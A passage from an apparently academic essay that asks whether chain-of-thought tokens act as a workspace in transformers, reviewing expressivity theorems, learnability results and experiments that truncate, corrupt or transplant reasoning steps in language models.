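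A narrow channel can also limit errors. If a model feeds a slightly wrong vector back to itself a thousand times, the errors may build up. Choosing a token removes small errors, because any vector close enough to the right one produces the same token. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction guards against errors in a similar way, by rounding the numbers after each attention layer. A looped or continuous model might have to learn a similar correction to stay accurate over a very long chain.

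### Feedback without language

The strongest conclusion from these results is that a chain of dependent steps longer than the network's depth requires some form of feedback, but the feedback doesn't have to be in language. Results with filler tokens show that extra positions can't replace feedback, and the proofs about looped transformers and continuous thought show that vectors can provide it.

Defenders of written tokens can accept all of this and reply that it applies to other architectures. In a standard decoder, the token is still the only route from the last layer back to the first, so the claim that such models need written tokens for long chains still holds. The more general claim that long reasoning needs written tokens in any system does not.

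Even in a standard decoder, the tokens need not be words. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Keshav Ramji and others in which models learned, through reinforcement learning, to reason in an abstract code that people cannot interpret. The theorems apply equally to such a code and to English, since they require only that each token depend on the computation before it and that later passes can use it.

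## The view that expressive power says little about a workspace

The theorems about chain of thought describe which functions a network can compute, not how widely it makes its intermediate results available, so someone can accept all the proofs and still deny that they are evidence about a workspace. Four objections support this view, and some are considerably stronger than others.

### Finite models and unlimited prompts

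Theorists let the prompt grow without limit, but real models and brains are finite. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that real models have a fixed maximum length, for example 256,000 tokens. For any such maximum, a large enough network of fixed depth could in principle store the answer to every prompt within it.

The transformer may not have to be very large. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated the input lengths their constructions can handle at the depths of real models. With 32 layers, a transformer can recognise any regular language, and so follow any cup puzzle, for lists of up to 107 items. With 80 layers, the limit is about 440,000. Under the proof's idealised assumptions, an 80-layer model could therefore follow a list of swaps that fills a 256,000-token window without writing anything.

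The limits for deciding whether a route joins two towns are 128 towns and 2.1 billion towns. Merrill and Sabharwal call the 80-layer limits practically unbounded. That seems fair for lists, but the method for towns needs a blank token for every combination of three towns, or about 2 million tokens for 128 towns and $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion.

The theory is still useful for finite models because it predicts how fast the required resources grow. Each time a list doubles in length, a transformer needs only a few more layers to follow it. If its depth stays the same, its width has to grow faster than any polynomial, unless TC0 equals NC1. Researchers can test such predictions on small models. Merrill and Sabharwal ran experiments with permutations, and *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* reports that transformers with two to six layers learned to follow up to 16 references,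 one after another, through a text of 100 tokens. Each additional layer roughly doubled the longest chain they could follow with few errors, as expected if each layer doubles the distance covered, like in the looped method for finding routes.

The growth law already holds for six layers, so it clearly doesn't apply only in the infinite limit. But it predicts that combining two or three facts takes very little depth, so the objection stands for short reasoning.

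### What training can find

Proofs of expressivity also show only what the best possible weights could do, which may not matter much if training doesn't find those weights. This objection helps the case for written steps, because some tasks that a single pass can express seem almost impossible to learn without such steps.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed a measure of how hard a task is to learn directly. The "globality degree" is the smallest number of input tokens that one must look at together to get any useful hint of the answer, given that one also knows how often each token occurs. Formally, it is the size of the smallest set $S$ of positions for which, with some constant $c$,

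$$I\big(X[S],\, \hat{P}_X;\; Y\big) \ge n^{-c}$$

Here $X[S]$ stands for the tokens at those positions, $\hat{P}_X$ for the token counts and $Y$ for the answer. The mutual information $I$ measures how much information the tokens and counts give about the answer. This information may be small, but it must not shrink faster than an inverse power of the prompt's length $n$.

Suppose the roads on a map form either two separate rings of $n$ towns each or a single ring of $2n$ towns, and the model has to decide whether a route joins two marked towns. Any $n-1$ roads look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on this task and found that the training needed rose steeply with $n$. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once $n$ reached 7, a map of 14 towns.

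They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do noticeably better than guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as prompts grow, a limit called the globality barrier. They proved it for a variant with either three rings or one, and for unmasked transformers that start from random weights. The general claim remains a conjecture, as Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) note in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*.

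Written steps can overcome the barrier if training includes examples of what to write. When the model writes down each town as it follows the road, three tokens are enough to give a useful hint about the next town. When it writes down the running parity of a list of bits, two are enough. Transformers learned both tasks easily from such chains. But a scratchpad that the model has to learn to use by itself doesn't help, and Abbe and colleagues extended their proof for the ring variant to this case. So extra tokens and the serial steps they allow are not enough for learning.

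Models can also become too attached to the length of the chains they trained on. On maps with 24 towns, a model that had trained on routes of 6 steps reached perfect accuracy on them but failed on routes of 12. To fix this, Abbe and colleagues designed an "inductive scratchpad", in which each new state depends only on the question $Q$ and the latest state:

$$s[i+1] = g(Q,\, s[i])$$

The software hides the earlier states and renumbers the positions, so the model learns a single update rule $g$. After training on parity with up to 30 bits, models could handle 50 to 55 bits. For addition, one version of the method extended from 10 digits to 18 and another from 4 to 26, though the second required a less natural input format. The inductive scratchpad partly resembles a workspace, since one current state replaces the last and guides the next step. However, the researchers imposed this bottleneck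 through masking, and no separate modules compete to fill it.

### Learning parity from intermediate results

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a version of parity in which only some of the bits count and the model has to learn which ones. If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible sets. With unlimited random data, the answers for any two of these sets are uncorrelated, so the training signal hardly depends on which set is the right one. Let $F$ be a bound on the size of the model's gradients, which tell it how to adjust its weights. Averaged over all the sets, the squared difference between one set's training gradient and the mean is at most

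$$\frac{F^2}{1.8 \times 10^{18}}$$

Tiny errors in computing the gradient can drown out a signal this weak. (Parity isn't hard for every method. Gaussian elimination, which combines the examples directly, finds the right set quickly.)

Suppose the training data also contains the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then the parities of pairs of those results, and so on up to the answer. For 32 relevant bits this makes 31 values, and the model only has to learn which two earlier values produce each one. Across 100,000 examples, the right pair predicts the new value every time, while a wrong pair does so only about half the time. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn all the pairs in one weight update, provided it has enough examples and training supplies the correct earlier values.

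Their experiments included a model that applied the transformer to its own output 31 times but received feedback only on the final answer. It learned nothing, and replacing the repetition with several layers didn't help. This model could compute serially but had no labels for the intermediate steps. Li and colleagues' hint models had those labels but couldn't read their results back, and they also did worse on serial tasks than models with a written chain. Learning a long serial procedure seems to require both serial computation and labels for the intermediate steps.

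Lintilhac and Shaikh reached a similar conclusion for the parity of all the bits in a list. They assumed an idealised learner that finds small weights, which can change slightly without increasing its error much. Their bound on its error grows linearly with the length of the list if the model writes running parities, and exponentially if it answers at once. But both are upper bounds, so the second doesn't prove that learning to answer at once must fail.

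Learning can also depend on where the written steps come from. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes simple models that are easy to learn from the chains of a single source, and shows that learning can become hard when the chains come from several.

The learning results strengthen the case for written steps, but mainly as training material. In each successful experiment, the researchers already knew a good way to break the task down. The results also don't show that a model must keep writing steps once it has learned the task, since gradually removing the written steps can move some of the computation into its layers.

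### A single neuron with serial power

A Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step computation, but it has no specialised modules that compete to write on its tape or receive its contents. If serial computing power were enough for a workspace, any programmable calculator with sufficient memory would have one.

Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) give a more extreme example in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, where the whole model is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each preceding bit by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. It then appends this bit to the text and repeats. They proved that such a neuron can simulate any circuit of threshold gates. For $n$ inputs and $s$ gates, it needs on the order of $s^2$ steps and $ns + s^2$ weights, however deep the circuit is.

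The construction assigns each gate a time slot, in which the neuron writes that gate's output. For example, a single threshold neuron can't compute the parity of two bits in one step, but a circuit can compute it with three gates. Gate A tests whether at least one input is 1, gate B tests whether both are, and gate C tests whether A's output is 1 and B's is 0. Suppose A, B and C have slots 1, 2 and 4. When the neuron computes C, A's output is three places back and B's is two places back, so the weight for "three places back" is 1 and the weight for "two places back" is −1. For the inputs 1 and 0, the neuron writes 1, 0, 0, 1. The third bit is padding, and the last is the answer.

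The padding is needed because the neuron uses the same weights at every step. If gates A, B and C were in slots 1, 2 and 3, the connections from A to B and from B to C would have to share the weight for "one place back". Magen and colleagues avoid such clashes by spacing the slots so that every pair is a different distance apart, based on a construction that Paul Erdős and Pál Turán published in 1941. With $s$ gates, there are $s(s-1)/2$ pairs, and each needs its own gap. The longest gap must therefore be at least $s(s-1)/2$, so the chain grows with the square of $s$. A marker bit in the prompt is one place further back at every step, so a different weight applies to it each time. These weights set each gate's threshold and force a 0 in the empty slots.

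With polynomially many steps, the neuron captures P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in the non-uniform setting, where no single procedure has to generate the circuits for all input lengths. P/poly contains all of P and even some problems that no computer can solve. For example, suppose the right answer for every input of length $n$ is "yes" if the $n$th computer program eventually stops, and "no" if it runs forever. For each length, a circuit that always outputs the same answer is correct, but no general procedure can determine which answer that is. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer, which uses the same weights for all lengths, reaches only P.

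The term "single neuron" understates the system's complexity a little. For 1,000 gates and 100 inputs, the neuron has on the order of a million weights, and a fixed procedure must first insert zeros between the input bits. It is easy to train from complete chains, though. Magen and colleagues trained a version on 4,000 records of an image classifier's internal activity, and it then agreed with the classifier on over 99% of test images. Learning from final answers alone is hard for these threshold neurons if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe they do.

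The neuron has serial power, but it has no modules working in parallel, no competition for entry and only one recipient for what it writes, so serial power does not imply a workspace. This does not refute the claim that a standard decoder needs written tokens for long chains, because that claim is about necessity, not sufficiency. The view that written tokens actually serve as a workspace is more vulnerable to this example, because its defenders need evidence of modules, selection and broadcast that the theorems about chain length do not provide.

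### Global availability in two layers

Making information globally available takes very little serial depth. A majority gate combines all its inputs at depth one, and an attention head that gives each of $n$ positions a weight of $1/n$ averages over the whole prompt in one layer. If 50 positions hold the results of 50 specialised computations, a head at a later position can select and copy the highest-scoring result in one layer, and every position after it can read that result in the next. These two layers provide competition, a bottleneck and something close to a global broadcast.

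Part of this argument uses "combine" in a weak sense. A majority gate with 1,001 inputs outputs one bit, so later operations get almost no information about any particular input. (Majority is one of the hard problems in the BAPO model, which measures communication instead of depth.) But the argument doesn't depend on majority gates, because the head that copies the winning result passes on much more than one bit.

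A better reply is that workspace theories require more than a single broadcast. In these theories, the workspace also links operations in new orders, with each result influencing what happens next. Ten operations can form a million sequences of six. A network with a separate pathway for each sequence would need a million pathways, while one that reuses the ten operations needs only six rounds. Those rounds must run serially, because each depends on the result of the one before.

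This reply shows that a workspace needs some serial depth, but not that it needs written tokens. If each round takes one layer to select a result, one to send it out and one to operate on it, six rounds take 18 layers. A 60-layer model has more than enough layers for that, as long as each of the ten operations is available at six different depths.

### What a theorem about workspaces would need

Most theorems about chain of thought treat the network as one machine that gives one answer. To say anything directly about a workspace, a theorem would have to start from a different kind of system. Suppose there are $m$ modules, and module $j$ has private information $x_j$ that the others cannot read. A workspace holds at most $b$ bits, written $w_t$ in round $t$. Every module proposes new content based on what it knows and what the workspace contains, and a selection rule decides what gets in:

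$$w_{t+1} = \text{select}\big(p_1(x_1, w_t),\, \dots,\, p_m(x_m, w_t)\big)$$

Without private information, the modules would not need a broadcast, but such information is hard to identify in a transformer because all the attention heads in a layer read the same residual stream. The limit of $b$ bits makes the modules compete. The theorem also has to require that the receivers use what they get. Each module's proposal must depend on $w_t$ and $x_j$ in combination, which rules out a module that only repeats the broadcast or ignores it. He and Wu tested for this dependence in their small language model by swapping the messages between modules. The proof with Faye, Grace and Xavier has private information and limited messages, but only Xavier has to use what the others send.

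A theorem of this kind could then state how many rounds a decoder can run before it has to write a token. If every layer can have a copy of every module, the number of layers sets the limit, as in the existing results. The limit changes if each module exists only once, say A in layer 10 and B in layer 40, because B's result can then return to A only through a written token. The sequence A, B, A, B, A, B then takes three passes, with a token written after each of the first two, although it has only six steps and the network may have 60 layers.

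Such a proof would connect written tokens to global broadcast, which must return content to the modules it came from. It would also apply to much shorter chains than the existing theorems do. But it would depend on the empirical assumption that trained models keep important knowledge or operations at only one depth.

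## What trained models do with and without written steps

Tests that make models answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, give indirect evidence about whether trained models store some of their knowledge at only one depth. They also show roughly how many dependent reasoning steps a model can do in one forward pass before it has to write.

### Combining facts without writing

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without combining two facts. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it may answer "United States" just because the actress and the country often appear together in its training text. To prevent such shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together during training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting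 Shortcuts?*).

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, used a similar control for chains of up to six facts from the public database Wikidata, such as who directed a film and when that person was born. They dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't next to each other, or in which an earlier entity's name gave away a later one. They then tested open models with reasoning switched off, under three conditions:

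- **Memory:** the prompt contains only the question. A chain counts only if the model can answer a separate question about each of its facts.
- **Prompt:** the prompt states the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that use the same relations.
- **Both:** the prompt states the facts under their real names, among 16 real decoy chains.

When the prompt supplied the facts, using invented names, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined two facts every time and three facts at least 94% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly with longer chains. Kimi, the best of the three, got 81% of the four-fact chains right, 58% of the five-fact chains and 29% of the six-fact chains, while the other two had fallen to chance by six facts. When the models had to rely on memory, they combined two facts only 37–64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time, although they had learned every fact.

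The results for two and three facts in the prompt are strong evidence that models can integrate content within one forward pass. The invented names rule out remembered answers, and the decoys require the model to follow the right chain. The drop after three facts is hard to explain by depth alone, because a lookup takes at least one layer and these networks have dozens. Either each lookup uses many layers, or training has not taught the models to chain more lookups.

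The gap between prompt and memory may be there because some knowledge is stored at only one depth. Attention can fetch a fact from the prompt in many different layers, but a model that works out the director above the layers that store directors' birth years has to write the name down before it can look up the year. This remains a guess, because accuracy figures can't show where the facts are stored. The idea also fits an older experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), where models fine-tuned on made-up facts failed to combine two of them but could succeed when one of the two was a real fact.

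If the guess is right, written tokens help with much shorter chains than the theorems about fixed depth suggest. In *Omanic* (2026), another test with questions that chain several facts, models that knew every individual fact answered the combined question correctly only about 60% of the time without a chain of thought. But written tokens can't replace missing knowledge. The benefit of a chain of thought shrank as the model got more of the facts wrong, and it disappeared at three.

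Real names raised accuracy on six-fact chains to 36–71%. Detkov and colleagues attribute this to the model drawing on both the prompt and its memory. But real names also make guessing easier. If a question starts from a 1970s film and ends with someone's birth year, many of the 17 candidate years will be implausible. The figures with invented names therefore measure integration better.

The same three models did much worse on the other benchmark. Its prompt lists the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes, each with about three neighbours and a random two-letter label. The models could name a neighbour of a given node 99–100% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 14% of the time, since about one node in seven is two steps away. Twelve other models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same drop.

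Models that can always combine two facts from a prompt can't take two steps through a network, probably because each lookup in a chain of facts has one result, while a node has several neighbours. The model has to choose one neighbour, choose one of that node's neighbours, and check that the second node isn't the starting point or directly connected to it. The number of hops is therefore a poor measure of how much dependent work a question takes.

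### Arithmetic with more and more steps

Kurtulush tested how much a chain of thought helps as problems get longer. He gave Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B the same questions twice, once with room for little more than the answer and once with up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. On GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder mathematics problems), the chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, it added 0 to 4.6 points.

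For Qwen-2.5-32B, accuracy by the number of steps in the problem was:

| Steps | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with chain | MATH, answer only | MATH, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% | 46% | 88% |
| 2–3 | 54% | 95% | 31% | 88% |
| 4–6 | 18% | 92% | 22% | 85% |
| 7 or more | 7% | 93% | 15% | 83% |

As problems require more steps, accuracy falls steeply without a chain of thought but hardly changes with one. Only 14 GSM8K problems had seven or more steps, and the step counts for MATH are estimated roughly from the number of equations. Memorised answers don't explain the pattern, because the chain still added 60 to 65 points to accuracy when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems.

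But in the top row of the table, writing raised accuracy on one-step problems from 54% to 98%. These problems need no long chain of dependent operations, so something other than serial depth must account for part of the gain. Writing also gives the model far more total computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of this extra computation from that of storing intermediate results. He also labels GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", a loose use of the term, since most GSM8K problems have fewer than seven steps.

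In one case the chain clearly did harm. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote correct programs 74% of the time when it went straight to the code, but only 46% when it reasoned first. Llama-3.1-8B gained 9 points from reasoning first, and Qwen-2.5-32B gained 23. Because a program takes many tokens, the "answer only" condition allowed 256, so it didn't test a single pass. Kurtulush doesn't explain the drop. His breakdown of HumanEval by depth is unreliable, because the figures for Qwen-2.5-32B without a chain average about 16%, while he reports 62% for the whole benchmark.

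The study is good evidence that these models need to write to solve longer arithmetic problems reliably, but it doesn't show that the limit is the one in the theorems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this distinction for an even simpler task, adding up a list of numbers. The task is in TC0, so a network of fixed depth could do it, but the frontier models of the time failed after a few additions without a chain. They also couldn't multiply two matrices without thinking tokens. The paper warns that future models might learn to do the additions all at once.

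Small transformers trained for a single task show how much a pass can hold when training goes well. He and colleagues trained models to combine random lists of even permutations of five objects, with feedback on the running product at every position but no way to read their results back. They then measured how far into a list a model could still compute the product correctly:

| Layers | Permutations combined in one pass |
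|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

These numbers barely depended on the length of the full list. If the networks handled one permutation per layer, those with 2, 4 and 8 layers would stop at 2, 4 and 8 permutations, so they must combine many permutations in parallel. Memorised shortcuts can't explain the results, because the lists are random and there are 60 possible answers.

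Large language models did far worse on the same problem in words. He and colleagues described an object, a starting orientation and a series of rotations, and asked Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters for the final orientation. The prompt listed what each rotation does to every orientation. Without a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right, even with four rotations. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B got 62% of the four-rotation problems and 29% of the eight-rotation problems right.

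He and colleagues count this as a success for their theory, which predicts that accuracy without a chain must fall to chance on such problems. But the theory applies only to sufficiently long lists, and a list of four rotations is short. The models also failed on two versions of the problem that a fixed-depth network can solve at any length. The result is better evidence for the view that expressive power predicts little about how trained models perform. These models failed because they hadn't learned the task, well before they reached any limit on what their layers could compute.

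### The "Deterministic Horizon"

Written reasoning may also become unreliable as problems require more steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on puzzles that require finding a series of moves to turn one arrangement into another. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of moves that solves it. Accuracy fell below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31, depending on the model and task. GPT-4o, for example, solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and less than 10% beyond depth 50. Models solved 17–42% of the puzzles with a written chain of thought and 76–94% when they could also use tools such as a program interpreter.

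Guo and colleagues blame attention. As the chain grows, they argue, attention spreads over more text, so each step is more likely to go wrong than the last. They write the error rate at step $d$ as

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the initial error rate, $\gamma$ measures how fast attention deteriorates and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which the model can keep track of its own earlier results. The chance of completing $m$ steps without an error is then at most

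$$\exp\left(-m\,\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

Even a constant error rate per step would make accuracy fall with depth. If 78% of 10-step solutions are error-free, a constant rate would leave $0.78^3$, or 47%, at 30 steps and 29% at 50. GPT-4o did worse, so depth must add some further difficulty. One possible source is search, because the number of possible move sequences grows exponentially with their length. A model could track every arrangement perfectly and still not find the solution. The curve also compares different puzzles rather than longer and shorter reasoning about the same puzzle, so it can't establish the paper's claim that extended reasoning *causes* the failures.

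The paper's theoretical argument is also weak. Its bound on how much information attention can read is about 18,000 bits for GPT-4o, while an arrangement of 16 objects takes 44 bits to encode, so Guo and colleagues agree that total capacity isn't the problem. They measured how attention spreads out as the task grows, but this spreading accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate. They attribute the rest to a decline in attention to the relevant tokens, which they did not measure separately. The data determine only the ratio of $\gamma$ to $L_{\text{eff}}$, so the individual values are assumptions.

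Fine-tuning on solutions of the ideal length improved accuracy by less than 3 points, which Guo and colleagues take as support for an architectural ceiling. But one unsuccessful attempt at training can't establish a ceiling for all possible weights, and two other results are direct counterexamples. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write the running product combined lists of 128 permutations with perfect accuracy, and Brösamle and Eckstein's 12-layer model solved Sudokus that took millions of tokens. The horizon suggests that current models may be unreliable at long exact procedures, but it isn't a property of written reasoning in general.

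### Erasing, cutting and shuffling a chain

A chain can improve accuracy even if its content doesn't matter, for example by giving the model extra positions to compute at. To test whether the content matters, researchers alter a chain after the model writes it and check whether the answer changes.

The small transformers trained on permutations needed the content of their chains to answer correctly. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, the level of guessing. Accuracy also fell to chance, from between 71% and 80%, in models that had gone through reinforcement learning with a reward only for the right answer.

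He and colleagues then edited the reasoning of four open models, Qwen3-32B and three smaller DeepSeek-R1 distillations, on competition mathematics. After each edit, the model had to answer immediately. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered scores by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. The models still solved 13–33% of these problems, and the largest model solved the most. On two years of the harder AIME competition, filler lowered Qwen3-32B's scores by 82 and 69 points. So the models can solve some easier problems without reasoning in text, but almost none of the hard ones.

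Keeping only the first part of the chain shows what the final pass contributes. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, the results were:

| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers | Problems where the kept part already contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

The two columns rise together, which suggests that the model mostly found an answer it had already written and could rarely finish an incomplete argument in one pass. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the sentence with the answer was still there. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain did, although the answer still appeared in 33–45% of the shuffled texts.

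He and colleagues conclude from a theorem about the final pass and these experiments that all the serial reasoning happens in the chain. This is true in that the last pass adds almost nothing, but each token of the chain also came from a forward pass, which may have combined several earlier results. The experiments are strong evidence that models need the content of their written steps for hard problems. They are much weaker evidence about whether the combining happens in the text or in the passes that produce it. Testing this would require changing a step and letting the model continue reasoning.

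### Corrupting a single step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with problems that a model had already solved. They changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

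| Benchmark | Accuracy before any change | Wrong answers after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87% | 4% |
| MMLU | 75% | 22% |
| BBH | 58% | 41% |

The harder a benchmark is for the model, the more often a false step leads to a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trend. False steps affected a DeepSeek model trained to reason less overall, and their effect varied less between easy and hard tasks.

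Since the table compares different kinds of errors, Jia and Mu also made the same kind of change on easy and hard problems. Changed numbers led to wrong answers 16 times as often on BBH's multistep arithmetic (64.5%) as on GSM8K. They attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to task difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. The second figure is probably too low, because on the same multistep arithmetic problems, false statements led to wrong answers about a fifth of the time, compared with nearly two-thirds for changed numbers.

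A model can give a wrong answer without following the false step, because on a hard problem it may be right once and wrong the second time for other reasons. Human annotators checked one group of BBH cases that a simple rule had classified as following the error, and judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of them. Jia and Mu say this affects the size of the effect within BBH but not the overall trend.

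Without a chain, Kurtulush's models lost more than half of their accuracy on GSM8K problems, yet Gemma still got the right answer 96% of the time with a falsified step in its chain. The models differ, but the main explanation is probably that a model needs some written steps without depending on any particular one. After a corrupted step, the question and the earlier steps are still in the context, so the model can use attention to retrieve the correct number and write new steps.

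*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) supports this explanation. Deleting or replacing one step while leaving the rest of the chain in place rarely changed the answer. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from the other steps. The evidence shows only that single steps are replaceable, although Jia and Mu call the chain "decorative" on easy tasks.

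This is a problem for the idea that the newest written step serves as the workspace. If it did, a false step should determine the next stage of reasoning, as it often does on hard problems. On easy ones, the forward pass compares the false step with older content in the cache, and its output often follows the older content instead. This is some evidence that much of the integration happens within the pass, although the model may also need several new tokens to recover from the error.

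### Relaying an answer or recombining its content

When a corrupted step changes the answer, the model may have combined the step with other information or copied its content. He and Wu's football test separates these two possibilities in networks made of modules. In the original story, Jeff has the ball in the room and Bill is in the hospital. The transplanted message comes from a story in which Bill has the ball in the kitchen. An answer of "room" means that the receiving module did not use the message, "kitchen" that it relayed a finished answer, and "hospital" that it combined "Bill" with its own information.

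The three places have to be different. If Bill were in the hospital in both stories, relaying and recombining would give the same answer, as they do in the usual version of this kind of experiment. Cutting the connection between the modules wouldn't distinguish relaying from recombining, because the network would fail either way.

He and Wu also found that, in the small model that recombined in 97% of cases, the message changes which record the receiving module looks up, from Jeff's to Bill's. When they restored the module's original memory queries but left the new message in place, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they installed only the new queries, without the new message, the effect was the same as that of the whole transplant, again in 2,047 cases.

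In another version, one module sent the same message to three others, which stored people's locations, colours and access rights. In 84% of cases after a transplant, all three gave the answers expected from recombination, compared with 3% before. This comes very close to integration as defined here, because different operations use the same content. But the model has only 6.9 million parameters, and its modules can communicate only through the workspace.

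He and Wu also tried the test on an ordinary pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model writes a name and, in a later turn, looks it up in a table of codes. When they replaced the internal representation of the written name with one from another run, answers that matched recombination rose from 12 to 71 out of 128. In 70 of the 72 cases where the answer changed, they could undo and reproduce the change by altering only how the answer's position attended to the table.

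This is direct evidence that a written token can supply one part of a combination while a later forward pass combines the parts. It gives some support to both the view that tokens matter and the view that integration happens within a pass. The evidence is modest because it comes from one small model and a single lookup, and the effect appeared in little more than half of the cases.

A similar test, proposed here, could show what longer written reasoning does. The model reads the original story and writes "Jeff has the football". Researchers then change that sentence to "Bill has the football" and let the model continue. If it answers "room", it has relied on the prompt instead of the edited sentence, as models often did on Jia and Mu's easy problems. If it answers "hospital", it has combined the edited sentence with the prompt's information about Bill. The answer "kitchen" would have no basis,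 because nothing in the text puts Bill there.

The researchers would then repeat the test, this time also copying in the keys and values that the model cached when it wrote the sentence about the other story. By the time it wrote "Bill", the model might already have worked out that the football was in the kitchen. If the answer now changes to "kitchen", the information must have come from the cache rather than the words. Comparing the two versions would show how much the answer depends on each. The researchers could also follow the same changed sentence with different questions, such as whether the person with the football is in the same place as Jeff, to test whether the model can use the content to answer them too.

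With the cup puzzle, the researchers could vary how much reasoning remains. In the example with ten swaps, the ball is at place 2 after the fourth. If they change the written "2" to "5", the remaining six swaps take the ball to place 2 instead of place 5. They could require an answer immediately after the changed digit, or let the model write one or more further places first. The number of swaps the model could still apply correctly in a single forward pass would show how far it can build on one written result before it needs another.
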